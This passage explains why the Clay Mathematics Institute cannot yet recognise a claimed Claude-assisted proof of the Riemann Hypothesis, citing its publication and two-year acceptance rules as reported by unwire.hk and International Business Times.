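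Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved on its website on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, and that the institute will consider a prize only after at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute therefore could not consider a prize before late 2028, however many programs accept the proof. This wait is not evidence against the proof, since the same rules would apply to a proof written by a person.
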